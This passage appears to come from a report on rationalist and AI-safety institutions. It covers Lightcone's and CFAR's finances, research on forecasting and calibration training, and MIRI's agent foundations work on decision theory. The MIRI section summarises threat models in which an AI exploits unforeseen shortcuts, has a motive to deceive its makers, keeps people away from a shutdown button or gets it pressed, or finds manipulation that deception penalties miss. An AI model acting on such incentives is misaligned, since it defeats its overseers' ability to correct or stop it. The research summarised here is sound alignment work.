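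Lightcone's support from Open Philanthropy was already shrinking in 2023. *Lightcone Infrastructure general support 2023* (2023) lists $2.59 million over two years for LessWrong and new projects. For everything else, it lists a $370,000 "exit grant", a last payment while the recipient looks for other money. Lightcone Infrastructure said that by the end of 2025 many of its former institutional funders had stopped giving or were giving much less. Oliver Habryka, who runs it, attributed this to political and institutional constraints on the funders, not to doubts about Lightcone's value. He was asking for donations at the time, so he had a reason to prefer that explanation, but Rose's opinion of LessWrong is consistent with it.

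Donors covered $3.1 million of Lightcone's roughly $6.3 million in costs in 2025, and income from customers covered the rest. The conference campus, Lighthaven in Berkeley, cost $3.6 million to run and earned $3.2 million, leaving donors to cover about $400,000. LessWrong and the other projects used another $1.7 million, and Lightcone also paid $1 million of mortgage interest that it had put off from 2024. With no overdue interest to pay, Lightcone needed about $2 million in donations for 2026, and Habryka expected to shut it down and sell the campus if it raised less than $1.4 million.

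Advertising wouldn't have saved LessWrong. Habryka estimated that it would bring in about $40,000 a year, while the site costs more than $1 million.

Lightcone survived, and in July 2026 it launched Lightcone Commons, a grants platform based on software it had helped to develop for the SFF. The platform lets several funders consider the same applications. Each funder ranks either projects or evaluators whose choices they want to follow, and funders who want the same project split its cost in proportion to their total budgets.

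Suppose Ann has $8 million to give and Ben has $2 million. Ann wants a project to receive $100,000 and Ben wants it to receive $150,000. They split the first $100,000 in proportion to their budgets, so Ann pays $80,000 and Ben pays $20,000. Ben then pays the last $50,000 alone, for a total of $70,000. The rule is meant to stop funders from holding back in the hope that someone else will pay. It only partly succeeds, because Ann could still leave the project off her list and let Ben pay for all of it.

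Tallinn offered $10 million for the first round if others matched it. Moskovitz planned to give about $5 million, two anonymous donors at least $5 million between them, and two grantmaking funds about $2 million each. With a few smaller sums, the pledges came to roughly $24 million, about 60% of it from Tallinn and Moskovitz. Habryka expected to give out $15 million to $25 million in the round and hoped to repeat it every three months. Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy* announced in November that the first round's grants had been decided.

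The platform may also change Lightcone's finances. It charges funders 3% on top of each grant, with discounts for the largest, and the evaluators get another 2%. Four $20 million rounds a year would earn Lightcone up to $2.4 million before costs, more than it needed from donors in 2026.

Many of the evaluators run organisations that could apply. The first group included Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, Habryka himself, and the head of one of the participating funds. Mowshowitz, who founded Balsa and sits on CFAR's board, was another. He praised the platform in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* and said there that he would be an evaluator. In a field this small, the people who understand the work often do it themselves, and funders are free to ignore the evaluations. Still, a grant from the platform to one of these groups is weaker evidence of outside approval than a grant from an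 unconnected funder.

### The loss of FTX's money

In 2022 the community suddenly lost a large donor. Sam Bankman-Fried had become the movement's newest billionaire through his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX. In February his foundation opened the FTX Future Fund to pay for work on the long-term future, and by the end of June the fund had committed about $132 million. FTX went bankrupt in November, and the fund's staff resigned, warning that the fund would probably be unable to honour many grants it had promised.

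Researchers lost money they had planned around. Some who had been paid worried that they would have to return the money, because a bankruptcy court can reclaim a failed company's gifts. Effective Ventures, then the legal home of the Centre for Effective Altruism, agreed to return about $27 million. Open Philanthropy paused most new funding commitments for work on the long-term future while it reconsidered how good a project had to be to receive a grant.

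Competition for the remaining money grew. As an SFF recommender in 2021, Mowshowitz struggled to find worthy applicants. In 2024 he found plenty, and by 2025 many good ones were growing too large for the fund to support. FTX's collapse is only part of the reason. ChatGPT came out the same month, and interest in AI safety rose sharply afterward.

The next large source of money carries a similar risk. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported in September that up to $40 billion a year in new giving depended on the stock market listings of two AI companies. Anthropic has since listed. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspected that Tallinn and Moskovitz also have much of their wealth in AI. If so, a crash in AI shares would hit old and new donors together, and having more funders would offer little protection. One person Chen consulted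 thought money for AI safety might matter much less after such a crash, because AI progress would have slowed. But Balsa and others whose work has nothing to do with AI would still need the money.

### What a few donors do to the choice of topics

The most obvious effect is that money earmarked for a topic attracts work on that topic. Max Harms runs a small fund for research on corrigibility, the property of an AI that lets people correct it or switch it off. In *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work*, Harms (2026) explains that he gave out $27,000 in July and another $48,000 in September, to about two dozen researchers. He hopes the prizes will become large and regular enough for people to aim for them. The sums are tiny compared with MIRI's budget, but few people work on corrigibility, so the prizes may be enough to influence what some of them work on. In the autumn, Lightcone Commons'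 *Apply via the Epistemics Fund* invited applications to another themed fund, which the nonprofit Ought sponsors.

Researchers also adapt to funders without being told to. Mowshowitz argued that having to keep justifying themselves to funders badly distorts people's work, because they drift towards what is easy to explain. He advised donors to look for good projects that fit nobody's mission statement, since the obvious ones probably have money already. His own blog depends on anonymous, nearly unconditional support, which he says leaves him free to write what he likes. His argument is plausible, but he has an interest in that kind of funding, and measuring the effect would require comparing researchers with and without such support.

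A funder's concern for its reputation can matter as much as its opinion of the research. If Habryka is right about why Lightcone lost its institutional support, LessWrong came close to losing its staff for reasons unrelated to the quality of the site. A project that gets most of its money from one foundation can't ignore that foundation's embarrassment the way it could if the foundation were one of a hundred medium-sized donors.

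MIRI is a useful counterexample. It moved from alignment research to campaigning for a halt during six years without fundraisers, when it lived largely on gifts from 2020 and 2021. In December 2025 it still didn't know how many of its old supporters would fund the new work, so it is unlikely to have changed topic to please donors. Its reserves let it make the change before finding out who agreed. Lightcone, with a few months' money in the bank, did not have that freedom.

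## Research on how people can reason better

In 2019, ten years after LessWrong opened, a user called Raemon asked on the site what the big open questions in human rationality still were. Raemon described the field roughly as the study of how to have the best beliefs and make the best decisions with a human brain. The answers are a good record of what experienced members thought they didn't know, but they fall short of a research agenda because they name many problems and few ways of working on them.

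### The 2019 list

Scott Alexander gave the most orderly answer, an outline in nine parts, much of it about individual judgement. Before people can test an idea, they have to pick a question worth answering, check that their whole way of looking at it isn't wrong, and think of the idea. Alexander suspected that people who already have one explanation are unreasonably bad at thinking of a second. He put prediction and calibration after these steps.

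Other users added problems from their own experience. One wanted to know how to notice an improvement of 10% or less in something hard to measure, because once the easy gains are gone, progress comes from many small ones. Another, a researcher funded by CFAR, had avoided certain sounds for 25 years without recognising their own sensitivity to sound, and wondered what other basic facts about themselves they were missing.

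Better decisions also require people to know what they want. A long-standing contributor collected 14 unsolved problems from their own old posts. Several belong to decision theory, but others concern values, including how much weight to give other people's interests, what to do when unsure which moral theory is right, and which part of the mind holds a person's real values. Someone else complained that they couldn't find their utility function because their values seemed to change from hour to hour. This complicates the definition of instrumental rationality as achieving one's values, which assumes that those values are reasonably stable.

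Several answers were about groups. One user thought the most important problem was how to keep beliefs accurate under the political pressures that arise in any group, because a group that fails at this will waste what its members have learned individually. Alexander asked how a community can avoid becoming insular without admitting every homeopath who claims that homeopathy is rational.

A few people doubted the whole project. One member of the Seattle community enjoyed LessWrong but could name very few decisions that a rationality technique had changed, none of them important. They asked why rationality deserved more of their time than the computer game StarCraft.

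*Open problems in human rationality*, a follow-up post by another user, tries to answer nearly every question in Alexander's outline. On calibration, for example, it advises practising until 60% and 70% confidence feel physically different. Most of the answers are a line or two long and give no evidence. A reader suggested taking on fewer questions and arguing for the answers.

### Whether rationality is one skill

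The user Thrasymachus thought the community had neglected two more basic questions, and that academic psychologists had better answers to them. The first was whether rationality is a single thing. "Physical fitness" is a useful term because people who do well at one kind of exercise tend to do well at others. If avoiding overconfidence had nothing to do with avoiding other errors, "rationality" would just be a name for a collection of unrelated skills, and it would make more sense to teach each one separately.

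Thrasymachus' main evidence was the Comprehensive Assessment of Rational Thinking, a set of tests by the psychologist Keith Stanovich and colleagues. According to Thrasymachus, the parts that measure rationality most purely correlate with each other at only about 0.2. Those parts include tests of overconfidence, base-rate neglect (ignoring how common something is) and framing (answering differently when the same choice is worded differently).

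Stanovich's published work supports the general point that a person can be good at avoiding some reasoning errors and bad at avoiding others. In their 2016 book on the test, *The Rationality Quotient*, Stanovich, Richard West and Maggie Toplak treat rationality as many different abilities, habits and pieces of knowledge, though they also add the results into a total score. In 1998, Stanovich and West reported that people with higher cognitive ability were less prone to framing effects and to the error about Bill the jazz-playing accountant. High ability was not enough to protect people from overconfidence or from hindsight bias, the feeling after an event that one knew it would happen.

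A correlation of 0.2 is weak. A person's score on one test accounts for only 4% of the variation in another (0.2² = 0.04). But short tests are noisy, and noise hides part of the true relationship. If half the variation in each test were noise, the underlying skills would correlate at 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4. Weakly related tests can also produce a dependable total. With 20 tests that correlate at 0.2 on average, the standard formula for the reliability of the total gives

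(20 × 0.2) / (1 + 19 × 0.2) = 4 / 4.8 = 0.83

where 1 would mean no noise at all. An overall rationality score could thus rank people quite consistently and still be a poor guide to which mistakes any one of them will make.

None of this settles Thrasymachus' second question, whether rationality is a skill that people can train or a fairly fixed trait like intelligence. Correlations describe differences between people, so they don't show whether someone who practises one skill gets better at the rest. Thrasymachus feared that rationality training could turn out like "brain-training" games, which mostly made people better at the games. Even a narrow improvement can be worth having, though, just as a larger vocabulary is useful even if learning words doesn't make anyone more intelligent.

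### Double crux and trigger-action plans

Most of what CFAR teaches is separate techniques. One of them, double crux, is a method for two people who disagree. A crux is a belief that, if it changed, would change a person's mind about the main question. Suppose Priya wants to replace the boiler in a house she shares with Tom, and Tom objects.

1. They state the disagreement precisely: should they buy a heat pump this year?
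2. Each looks for a crux. Priya cares about the climate, but she realises that she would drop the idea if it raised their bills. Tom has complained about the noise, but he would put up with it if the pump saved them £300 a year.
3. They look for a crux they share. Here it is the effect on their bills, which Priya expects to fall a lot and Tom expects to rise.
4. They find out, by getting a quote and checking their energy use. If they can't settle the new question directly, they repeat the process on it.

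If they skipped the second step, Tom could spend an evening on noise levels and affect neither person's decision. The method works best when both people are honest about their reasons and can check the shared crux. It is less useful when a person has a dozen weak reasons, because no single one is a crux.

The technique is harder to practise than to describe. A user called cookie-penguin already knew the theory of cruxes before attending a workshop in January 2026, but found it much more useful to sit opposite someone while both tried to spot the crux and keep track of the argument (*My experience of the 2025 CFAR Workshop*). A typical good class had six to ten students, with about 20 minutes of examples and then 40 minutes of practice in pairs.

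A trigger-action plan, or TAP, is a way to turn an intention into a habit. Psychologists call this an implementation intention. The person first chooses a specific trigger that is hard to miss, such as "when I hear a statistic in a meeting". "When I'm being careless" is a poor trigger because people don't notice their own carelessness at the time. The person then chooses an action that takes a few seconds, such as asking "compared with what?". They imagine the trigger and the action together several times, try the plan for a week, and change the trigger if they keep missing it. TAPs suit small actions, so a plan to "write the report when I sit down" usually needs cutting down to "open the file".

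### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration training is mostly practice with quick feedback. Trainees answer many questions, give a probability that each answer is right, and see the correct answers. They then check what share of their answers at each probability were right. If only 70% of their "90%" answers were right, they should be less confident the next time they feel 90% sure. A computer can run the whole exercise. Open Philanthropy commissioned a calibration game for its staff and also released it to the public.

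The usual measure of a forecaster's accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, counting 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that didn't. Lower is better. Suppose a forecaster gives ten events a 90% chance each, and seven happen:

(7 × 0.1² + 3 × 0.9²) / 10 = (0.07 + 2.43) / 10 = 0.25

If the forecaster had said 70% each time, the score would have been

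(7 × 0.3² + 3 × 0.7²) / 10 = (0.63 + 1.47) / 10 = 0.21

Saying 50% to everything also scores 0.25, so the overconfident forecaster did no better than someone who knew nothing about the questions.

The score has two parts, calibration and refinement. In the example, the calibration part is the squared gap between 90% and 70%, or 0.04. The remaining 0.21 is the refinement part, which measures how well the forecaster separated events that would happen from events that wouldn't. This forecaster didn't separate them at all, and neither would a second who said 70% every time. A third might give 100% to five of the events, all of which happen, and 40% to the other five, of which two happen. The second and third forecasters are both perfectly calibrated, but the third scores 0.12 and the second 0.21, because the third knew something about which events were more likely.

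Foster and Hart (2022) argued in *Calibeating* that calibration is a poor test of expertise, because a forecaster can always make their calibration error as small as they like without any knowledge of the subject. They also gave a procedure for removing the calibration error from anyone's forecasts while keeping the expertise. Roughly, a listener who has learned that an adviser's "90%" comes true 70% of the time can read it as 70%. Calibration training is therefore most valuable where there is no record of past forecasts to correct from, as when someone judges a new job or technology.

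Brier scores are only comparable between people who answered the same questions. In a set of 123 events from *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015), 23 happened. Someone who gave every event a 19% chance would have scored about 0.15 without understanding any of them.

### What forecasting experiments show

The strongest evidence that training can improve judgement comes from the Good Judgment Project, a university team that competed in a forecasting tournament run by an American intelligence research agency. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports the first two years. Volunteers with at least a bachelor's degree gave probabilities for 199 events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office by a certain date. In the first year,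 the researchers randomly assigned 1,593 of them to different conditions. Some got about 45 minutes of training in probability, which covered looking up how often similar events had happened, averaging several estimates and avoiding overconfidence. Some worked alone and others in online teams.

The table gives average Brier scores on the original 0-to-2 scale, which produces scores twice as large as the scale used in the example above. The columns show when during a question's open period people made their forecasts.

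| | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Alone, probability training | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Team, no training | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Team, probability training | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.19 |

Training cut the errors of people working alone by 6% to 10%. By the last week of a question, working in a team cut errors by 29%, which gives some support to the people who put group reasoning at the top of the 2019 list. Training helped teams less reliably in the second year. Trained team members did slightly worse than untrained ones in the first week of a question (0.40 against 0.38) and equally well in the last.

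In the second year, Mellers and colleagues also put the top 2% of forecasters into elite teams. These "superforecasters" scored 0.07 in the last week. Their success is good evidence that forecasting is partly skill, since people who had only been lucky would have fallen back towards the average. It doesn't show that ordinary people can learn to forecast as well, because the researchers picked the superforecasters for already being good.

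The effect of training lasted. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, analysed four years of tournaments and found that less than an hour of training improved Brier scores by 6% to 11%. The untrained group had received nothing, however, so the trained forecasters might have done better because someone had taken an interest in them. In a later experiment, reported in *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024), the control group instead read popular articles about forecasting that contained no advice on accuracy. The people who got about 30 minutes of real training still did better, by 0.56 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average trained forecaster beat about 71% of the control group.

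Short training therefore makes people somewhat better at forecasting. The participants were educated volunteers, most of them men, who answered clear questions and could see their scores. Nobody tested whether they also made better decisions about their careers or their health. The training resembles what LessWrong has always taught, but academic psychologists developed and tested it with government money.

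### What CFAR found out about its own workshops

CFAR's best-known study is more ambitious but much weaker. *2015 Longitudinal Study* (Keys, 2015) compared participants' survey answers from shortly before a four-day workshop with their answers about a year later. Of the 196 people who completed the first survey, 135 completed the second. The study had no control group. Keys explained that a randomised one would have meant finding people who wanted to attend and keeping them away for a year.

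Changes are given in standard deviations (d). A d of 0.3 would move a person from the middle of the original group to about the 62nd percentile. The largest improvements were in planning and finishing projects (d = 0.45), in finding emotions helpful instead of a hindrance (0.41) and in satisfaction with work or study (0.36). Happiness rose by 0.19 and conscientiousness by 0.24. Participants also said they picked up a useful new technique every 59 days, compared with every 98 days before. Income, hours worked and the number of useful conversations did not change significantly.

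The workshops had no detectable effect on cognitive biases, the community's original subject. This result means little, because the sample as a whole showed no significant overconfidence, anchoring (being pulled towards an irrelevant number) or framing effect. Another question tested whether people consider all the possibilities: Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George isn't. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, because if Anne is married, she is looking at George, and if she isn't, Jack is looking at her. The share of people who got it right rose from 34% before the workshop to 43% afterwards, but chance could easily produce that difference with so few people.

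Keys also acknowledged that people who gained nothing may have ignored the second survey. If everyone who dropped out had stayed the same, the true effects would be only 69% as large, and the 0.45 would fall to 0.31. Keys thought this too pessimistic, because effects were about the same in two groups where extra reminders had raised the response rate to 88%. Ageing is also unlikely to explain the results, because conscientiousness normally rises by about 0.03 a year at the participants' age, an eighth of the rise in the study.

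Two problems are harder to dismiss. The workshop teaches people which answers are good ones, which may bias what they report afterward. The two largest effects were on questions about planning and emotions, where CFAR's teaching makes the desirable answer obvious. People may also sign up when their lives are going badly and then recover regardless of the workshop. To check this, Keys asked five CFAR staff members whether participants tended to arrive at a high or a low point. Their average answer was close to neutral, at 0.4 on a scale from −10 to 10. This is weak evidence, and a control group would have settled the question.

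CFAR ran a small randomised trial in 2012 and found that participants became more emotionally stable and more confident of solving problems. But the trial measured many things in few people, which makes false positives likely. A member of a separate, non-randomised comparison group later complained that CFAR had never reported its results, and a CFAR researcher agreed that it should have.

For a while CFAR preferred its own measure. *No standard metric for CFAR workshops?*, a LessWrong discussion, describes how staff read survey answers from former participants and judged whether each person was now on a high-impact path, whether it was much better than their old one, and whether CFAR had played a significant part. They counted 18% as meeting all three conditions. The measure relied on participants' memories and on CFAR's own judgment of what counted as impact. Keys replied that standard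 psychological tests weren't much help either, because their results arrived months later, were too noisy to compare one workshop with the next, and couldn't show which class had worked.

Readers can easily make too much of these numbers. Cookie-penguin compared the 0.36 for work satisfaction with an effect of about 0.3 for antidepressants. A commenter pointed out that the antidepressant figure is the improvement over a placebo, while CFAR's figure is the total change over a year, whatever caused it. Cookie-penguin agreed and suggested comparing CFAR's participants with people who had attended an ordinary rationalist gathering. That would separate the effect of the classes from the effect of spending a few days among friendly, like-minded people.

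### From AI recruitment to a restart

In December 2016 CFAR announced that it would focus on improving the thinking of people who work on AI risk. Writing for CFAR, Anna Salamon recalls that a large majority of its donations between 2012 and 2020 came from people concerned about AI, who gave because it found recruits for MIRI or because they expected it to help in some other way. She now thinks this distorted the teaching. She was frightened about AI all the time, and paid most attention to participants who might do safety research or give money. Some participants came because they wanted to be made into more effective altruists.

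Some workshops were openly part of MIRI's hiring process. A person who helped run them recalled that about a quarter of the time went to Circling, in which people in a group talk about what they are feeling as it happens. The staff would have deep personal conversations with a participant and later decide in a meeting that the participant wasn't good enough. The person who recalled this thought the staff had handled it well overall and knew of no participant they had mistreated.

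In 2020 Salamon changed her mind about how an organisation like CFAR should work, and regular workshops stopped. Apart from a few small trials and four free workshops in the Czech Republic in 2022, CFAR was dormant for about five years. It held the first workshop of a pilot programme in November 2025 and planned the second, which cookie-penguin attended, for 21 to 25 January 2026 in or near Austin, Texas. It then announced another for 30 September to 4 October 2026 in the San Francisco Bay Area.

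About two-thirds of CFAR's new programme is old material. The rest is meant to get people to trust their own judgement and treat each technique as an experiment on themselves. All the instructors now work part-time, partly so that nobody's livelihood depends on CFAR's survival. The November workshop lost about $28,400. Salamon has said that if CFAR can't cover its costs under the new principles, it will close rather than go back to the old ones.

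Cookie-penguin's account of the January workshop is favourable but modest. Talking to instructors saved the user at least 20 hours on a research problem, but other experts could probably have given the same advice, and the trip may not have been worth the time, given the flights from Australia. One instructor had little hope of teaching all 19 skills to people who had none, but hoped to find people who had 17 and teach them the missing two, which differ from person to person. This is close to Thrasymachus' suggestion that rationality is a collection of separate skills.

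### Salamon's puzzles and her critics

When she announced the pilots, Salamon asked for help with three problems, including what data to collect to see how participants are doing and how CFAR affects them. She still doesn't expect much from formal trials, and CFAR acknowledges that randomised trials haven't verified most of its material. Screwtape, who runs the LessWrong survey, suggested that several groups put the same test questions to their members. If people at an ordinary meetup did as well as CFAR's alumni, CFAR would have reason to worry. This would be easy to do, but because people choose which group to join, it couldn't show that a workshop had caused a difference.

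Another puzzle was how to give people enough contact with reality while they experiment on their own minds. Salamon's model was the Burning Man festival, where people trying out new identities also have to repair complicated electronics in a desert and can see whether their repairs worked. Workshop participants have few such checks. Readers suggested drawing, woodwork and data puzzles with known answers.

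The last was how to keep people "intact". Many people in the Bay Area strike her as abstract and deliberately cobbled together, and she doesn't want her techniques to erode whatever let people function before.

A few people face a more serious danger. Salamon knows of two participants, out of about 1,800, who had a full manic or psychotic episode at a workshop or shortly afterwards. One had taken cannabis that another participant supplied. For comparison, she knows of one episode among people who had been about to attend. Nobody can calculate a difference in risk from this, because she didn't say how many people were waiting or for how long, and she may not have heard of every case. CFAR now advises people with a history of mania or psychosis to stay away, or at least to ask their psychiatrist first.

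Duncan Sabien, a former curriculum director who wrote CFAR's handbook, said he would strongly discourage his friends and family from going. He thought some staff had their own agendas, often undisclosed, that could come before participants' interests, and he didn't trust them to have changed. He gave no specific incidents and said he wasn't free to be more precise. Salamon denied that she or her colleagues had neglected their duty to individuals, but she agreed that CFAR had encouraged people to adopt the group's beliefs without working them out for themselves. Other former staff, including Lauren Lee, welcomed the restart.

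Another former participant said CFAR had finally got them to act on their goals, but the goal they acted on was learning how to make AI more capable, which they now regard as harmful. Better teaching wouldn't solve this problem, because a technique that helps people achieve their goals also helps them achieve harmful ones.

AI has also changed what is worth teaching. The Good Judgment experiments ended in 2015, before forecasters could ask a chatbot how often similar events had happened or what the best opposing argument was. Much of the 45-minute training taught people to work these out themselves. If a chatbot can do that for them, the skills early in Alexander's outline matter more, such as choosing the question and noticing that the whole approach is wrong. People would also need to catch themselves rewording a question until the chatbot's answer matches their view. A simple experiment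 would give every forecaster the same AI system and give the old training to a random half. If the trained half did no better, the old lessons would have lost most of their value for forecasting.

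## Decision theory and the mathematics of agents

The Sequences gave readers two standards, probability theory for beliefs and decision theory for actions. MIRI's researchers came to think both had gaps. Where a theory falls short, a person can fall back on common sense, but a superintelligence might follow the flawed rule to a disastrous conclusion. MIRI's attempt to fill the gaps grew into agent foundations, the mathematical study of what ideal reasoning and choice mean for an agent that is part of the world it reasons about.

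### Why MIRI wanted new mathematics

MIRI published its research programme in December 2014. *Our new technical research agenda overview* (MIRI, 2014) lists six supporting papers, one for each main problem. The main report, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), argued that testing alone could never justify enough confidence in a superintelligence.

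One of their examples was a 2002 experiment in which a genetic algorithm (a program that evolves solutions by trial and error) had to design an oscillator. The algorithm turned the tracks of a circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. A simulation of the board would not have revealed this trick, because the programmers would have left out the nearby computers. A superintelligence would find far stranger shortcuts, and a single bad one could be catastrophic. Its designers would therefore need to know exactly what problem it was meant to solve, and why they should expect it to solve that problem. Researchers can start on the first question with pen and paper, but the second has to wait until there are real systems to study.

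MIRI wanted a description of general intelligence like the one Claude Shannon gave of chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe had argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Shannon described perfect play as a search through a tree of moves and replies. The full tree is far too big for any computer to search, but engineers can use it to understand what their shortcuts are approximating.

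Soares and Fallenstein conceded that in many fields people built working machines before they had the theory. They claimed only that theory should come first where mistakes can kill people. They chose problems that few people were studying, that mattered more for safety than for making AI powerful, and that nobody could safely leave to an AI. For example, an AI with a motive to deceive its makers should not be trusted to work out how to remove that motive.

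The six problems were:

- **World-models.** The standard theory of ideal prediction, by Ray Solomonoff, places the predictor outside the world it observes. A real AI runs on hardware inside that world. It also has to find its goals in whatever model of the world it learns. An AI told to make diamonds, defined as an arrangement of atoms, has a problem if its physics turns out not to contain atoms in the expected form.
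- **Decision theory.** What makes an action the best one available, when the agent is a program that will in fact take only one?
- **Logical uncertainty.** How should a reasoner assign probabilities to mathematical claims it hasn't had time to work out?
- **Trust in successors.** How can an AI judge a smarter AI that it is about to build?
- **Corrigibility.** How can designers make an AI that accepts correction?
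- **Value learning.** People can't write down everything they care about, so how could an AI learn it reliably?

The problem of successors shows why MIRI thought existing mathematics was inadequate. An AI can't check in advance everything its successor will do, because then the successor wouldn't be smarter. It needs a general argument, such as "my successor reasons as I do, and my reasoning is sound". But Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. An AI that relied on proofs could therefore fully trust only successors with weaker systems than its own, so each generation would have to be weaker than the last. MIRI found ways around this in toy models, but no general solution.

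The shutdown problem is an equally simple toy version of corrigibility. Suppose an AI gets 10 points for finishing its task, and its designers also award points for shutting down when someone presses a button. If shutting down earns 8 points, the AI has a reason to keep people away from the button, and if it earns 12, the AI has a reason to get the button pressed. At exactly 10 the AI has neither reason, but it also has no reason to repair a broken button or to build one into a successor. Soares and Fallenstein expected penalties for deception to fail as well, because the AI would look for manipulation that the definition of deception didn't cover.

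### Newcomb's problem

The philosopher Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969. A woman faces an open box that contains $1,000 and a closed box that contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take both boxes or only the closed one. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has already predicted her choice. If the prediction was that she would take only the closed box, the predictor put the million in it. Otherwise, the predictor left it empty.

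Evidential decision theory tells people to choose the action that would be the best news. It uses conditional expectation, the average payoff given that the action occurs:

one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

two boxes: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000

Under causal decision theory, people should consider only what their action causes. The predictor has left, so the choice can't change what is in the closed box. If the probability that it is full is p, taking one box is worth $1,000,000 × p, and taking both is worth $1,000,000 × p + $1,000, which is $1,000 more whatever p is.

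The theories disagree even when the predictor is only slightly better than chance, because one box is better by the evidential calculation once her accuracy exceeds 50.05%.

Evidential decision theory has trouble with the smoking lesion problem, in which an imaginary lesion makes people enjoy smoking and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Someone who would enjoy a cigarette has no reason to refuse it. But smokers are more likely to have the lesion, so taking the cigarette would be evidence of having it, and the usual version of the theory implies that the person should refuse. Philosophers have proposed refinements that avoid this result, though some of these also imply taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

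The puzzle matters for AI because programs can be copied and read. Soares and Fallenstein described a program that plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own copy. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Causal reasoning treats the copy's move as fixed and recommends defection, even though the copies can't choose differently. They also cited a 2014 result by Mihály Bárász and colleagues, who let programs examine each other's source code. A program that cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate will cooperate with its own copy, and an opponent that always defects can't exploit it.

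### Functional decision theory and its critics

MIRI's proposed answer is functional decision theory. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) treats a decision as the output of a mathematical function that more than one physical system may compute. Two calculators on opposite sides of the world both give 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048, although neither affects the other. Similarly, an accurate predictor computes the agent's decision function in advance. The agent should therefore ask which output of this function would lead to the best result, taking into account every system that computes it.

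All three theories maximise the same formula for expected utility:

EU(a) = Σ P(a ↪ o) × U(o)

Here U(o) is the value of an outcome o, and P(a ↪ o) is its probability in the hypothetical case where the agent does a. The theories differ in how they construct that case. An evidential agent imagines learning that she did a. A causal agent imagines changing her physical act and whatever it causes. A functional agent imagines changing the output of her decision function and everything that depends on it, including predictions. She therefore takes one box in Newcomb's problem, where the prediction depends on her decision function, and smokes in the smoking lesion problem, where the lesion doesn't depend on it.

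Yudkowsky and Soares's best case for a new theory is one in which both of the old ones do badly. A driver finds someone dying in the desert and offers a lift in return for $1,000, payable at a cash machine in the city. She can't enforce the deal, but she judges with 99% accuracy whether the passenger really will pay. Once safely in the city, a causal or evidential agent sees no reason to pay. The driver can usually tell this in advance, and leaves them behind. If death is as bad as losing $1,000,000, the averages are:

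payer: 0.99 × −$1,000 + 0.01 × −$1,000,000 = −$10,990

non-payer: 0.99 × −$1,000,000 = −$990,000

| Problem | Causal | Evidential | Functional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Take both boxes | Take one box | Take one box |
| Smoking lesion | Smoke | Refrain | Smoke |
| Prisoner's dilemma against a copy | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Hitchhiker, after reaching the city | Refuse to pay | Refuse to pay | Pay |

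Causal decision theorists such as the philosopher James Joyce typically reply to Newcomb's problem that the predictor rewards irrational people. Yudkowsky and Soares answered that she rewards an action, however people arrive at it. They argued that a predictor would be unfair if she paid people only for choosing the alphabetically first option because it came first, since she would be rewarding a method of deciding. They also thought it strange for a theory of rational choice to advise its followers to stop using it, as causal decision theory does when an agent can modify itself before meeting a predictor.

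The philosopher William MacAskill criticized functional decision theory on LessWrong in 2019 with a case in which following it seems absurd. Someone must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will certainly kill them if they take it, and the right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion cases put the bomb in the left box because she predicted that they would take the right one. MacAskill objected that under the theory they should take the left box even though they can see the bomb. This is because if their decision function gives "left", the predictor has almost certainly put no bomb in the box, and they save $100.

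Defenders reply that people who would take the left box almost never find a bomb in it, so they nearly always end up $100 richer. The two sides disagree about what a decision theory should judge. Choosing the bomb is irrational if the theory should judge an act in the situation the agent is actually in, but the left box looks better if it should judge a way of deciding across all the situations that might have arisen. Winning more money on average can't settle this, because critics dispute that the average over other situations is the right measure.

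Another philosopher, Wolfgang Schwarz, had raised a similar case in 2018. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If following the theory meant not having children, the man might never have been born. The theory therefore implies that he should have children, even though he already exists and his decision can't change that.

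Critics also doubt that the theory is precise enough to apply. MacAskill argued that whether two physical processes compute the same function depends on how an observer interprets them. Soares and Fallenstein had seen the difficulty in 2014, when they asked what counts as a copy if the other program uses a different language, or matches the agent's choice only 98% of the time. Yudkowsky and Soares admitted a related gap, since they had no satisfactory account of how to reason about a function giving an output other than its actual one. A function that outputs "one box" does so by logical necessity, so imagining a different output means imagining a contradiction. They called this the theory's main drawback compared with causal decision theory, but considered the difficulty technical, since people reason well enough about unproved mathematical claims that may turn out to be contradictions.

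Academic philosophers have taken some of this work seriously. In 2020 *The Journal of Philosophy* published "Cheating Death in Damascus", in which Benjamin Levinstein and Soares defended the theory.

### Logical induction

Probability theory has trouble with mathematical claims because it assumes that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of their beliefs. For example, if the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that fact follows from anything, including 1 + 1 = 2. Under the laws of probability, a consequence can't be less likely than what it follows from, so a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, without doing any calculation. Someone who hasn't calculated the digit would sensibly put the probability of a 7 at 10%.

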